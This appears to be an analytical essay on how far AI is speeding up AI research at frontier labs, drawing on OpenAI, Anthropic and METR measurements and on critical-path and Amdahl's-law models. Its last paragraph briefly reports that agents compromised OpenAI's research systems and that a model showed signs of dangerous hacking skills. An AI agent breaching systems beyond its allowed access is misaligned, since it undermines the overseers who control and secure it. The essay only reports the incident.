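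OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for model-serving code, which runs a finished model to produce answers.

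How much an agent speeds up work depends on its success rate, its speed, and the time lost when it fails. Suppose an agent takes a tenth as long as a person, and a person starts again from scratch whenever it fails. At a success rate of 46%, the average task takes 64% as long as before, so work goes about 1.6 times as fast. At 25%, it takes 85% as long, so work goes only about 1.2 times as fast.

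The 79% is less useful for shortening a chain than it looks. An agent that watches a training run saves a researcher many hours but doesn't shorten the run, unless it catches a fault that would have gone unnoticed overnight. Code that serves models, however, could well be on the critical path, because in reinforcement learning a model has to write millions of solutions, and slow serving code slows training.

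In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, on how much of its research AI carries out. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main results. In August Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude investigated how people did them. A separate Claude model then assigned the ratings, so the figures depend on Claude's judgement of its own contribution.

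By Amdahl's law, if the 26% of work that Claude leads had made up 26% of the critical path and now took no time, research would be only 1.35 times faster. The effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work. It could also be much smaller if Claude mostly leads tasks that weren't holding up other work.

A more direct approach is to time people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. METR randomly gave each researcher either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The random assignment makes this good evidence, though for only one kind of task. METR counted hours of active human work, so the result doesn't show how much sooner a project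 would finish.

From August to October, a small METR team also studied Anthropic as a whole, examining its records and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The team saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so if Trammell's ceiling exists, Anthropic may not be close to it.

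The doubling is uncertain. The factor could be from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

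### How much faster must researchers be to double progress?

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If each normally supplies half the improvement, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of improvement to double. Cotra gives a range of two to three times.

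Better methods in turn need both labour and experiments. In a simple formula that gives the two equal weight, progress on methods is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of progress with the same chips takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for this step is 4 to 9 times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about 10 times. That is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

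Others get very different numbers from the same kind of reasoning. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that people would have to work about five times faster to double progress, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at around eight. Anthropic had suggested that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing, or about 40-fold, which Redwood finds very hard to believe.

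Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress on methods as proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. If labour becomes four times as productive and nothing else changes, progress is 2.1 times faster. If experiment compute also quadruples, progress is four times faster. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers speed up has strong reason to buy them more compute, and that after allowing for this, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

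The disagreement over AI's share is partly about how to divide the credit. If Anthropic gave its researchers more compute because AI had made them faster, without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra compute. If it would have given them the compute anyway, the compute's contribution should be counted separately from AI's.

Unlike a prerequisite graph, formulas of this kind let enough labour make up for any lack of compute. With Tadepalli's formula, researchers who worked 10,000 times faster on the same chips would improve methods nearly 160 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, if a step that takes a tenth of the chain's time can't be sped up, the whole chain can become at most ten times as fast. The choice of model hardly matters if progress only doubles or triples, but it matters a great deal for an explosion, and here Trammell's objection to ordinary models seems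 right.

### Which steps are hard to divide?

Training is the clearest example, because each adjustment to a model starts from the result of the last one. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds of reinforcement learning, and in every round the model had to write its solutions one token at a time. If each round took at least one minute regardless of the number of chips, the run would take at least 7.2 days. Trammell points out that more compute lets a company run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment.

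Experiments that need earlier results are more flexible. Suppose researchers want the best of 1,024 values for some setting, each test takes a week, and a test shows only whether a value is too high or too low. They can trade extra tests for time:

| Tests run at once | Total tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 weeks |
| 31 | 62 | 2 weeks |
| 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 week |

A single researcher running one test a week halves the range each week. A team running 31 tests at once divides the range into 32 parts, picks one and repeats this the next week. Finishing in two weeks instead of ten takes about six times as many tests, and finishing in one week takes about 16 times as many as finishing in two.

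Trying every possibility and keeping the best works only when researchers can list the possibilities in advance. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters that can each take only two values. It has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, far too many to store, so nobody can try them all. Researchers have to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment, and good judgement about what to try shortens the chain of experiments without extra chips.

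Smaller experiments also help, because researchers can learn from many more two-day runs in a month than two-week runs. Scaling laws make small runs more informative, but researchers eventually have to do a large one because some ideas help only at that scale.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a post on LessWrong, models research as a chain of three steps. Researchers test ideas on a small scale, run the best one at full scale, and then find out whether the higher scores are worth anything in real use. The post assumes that AI quickly gets better at predicting which small results will hold up at full scale, but improves only a sixth as fast at judging real value. AI that beats top experts then arrives in February 2029. If both skills improve at the faster rate, it arrives in June 2027. The slower rate is an assumption, so the model is better evidence of how much one slow step could matter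 than of whether that step really is slow.

Researchers most often mention compute as a limit. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Compute came up in 11 interviews and data in five. One researcher called human time a "massive binding constraint" that would disappear once models could judge their own answers.

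Fifteen of them also distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder to automate. Two thought that coming up with ideas was easy but telling good ones from bad was hard. People at the leading companies tended to see a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviews came before most of the acceleration that METR measured. Epoch AI's early test results are more recent, and Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* sums them up as "No".

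### How the critical path moves

When AI speeds up some steps and not others, an idea that once had float can start to delay the project. Suppose a company needs two things before it can start a three-month training run: software, which its programmers need ten months to write, and a better way of grading long answers, which somebody elsewhere will publish in month 6. Training starts in month 10 and ends in month 13. The grading method has four months of float, so publishing it sooner would not make training end sooner.

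Now suppose AI cuts the programming to two months. Training can't start until the grading method appears in month 6, so it ends in month 9. The programming takes eight months less, but the model arrives only four months sooner. The grading method is now the binding prerequisite, with a drag of four months, and the software has the float.

A past idea's float is therefore a poor guide to how much a similar idea would speed up progress today. When programming took most of the time, a clever way to evaluate models could often wait until the code was ready. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. It also thinks compute may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Better ways to choose experiments or get more out of each one could then make later models arrive sooner, even if the same ideas would have made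 little difference in 2020.

Safety work can become the slowest step too. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. On 7 August, it found early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking skills and required researchers to run the model in a more secure environment. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the number assigned to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI had plenty of chips for Astra that week, so buying more would not have sped up those experiments, but finishing the security work sooner probably would have.
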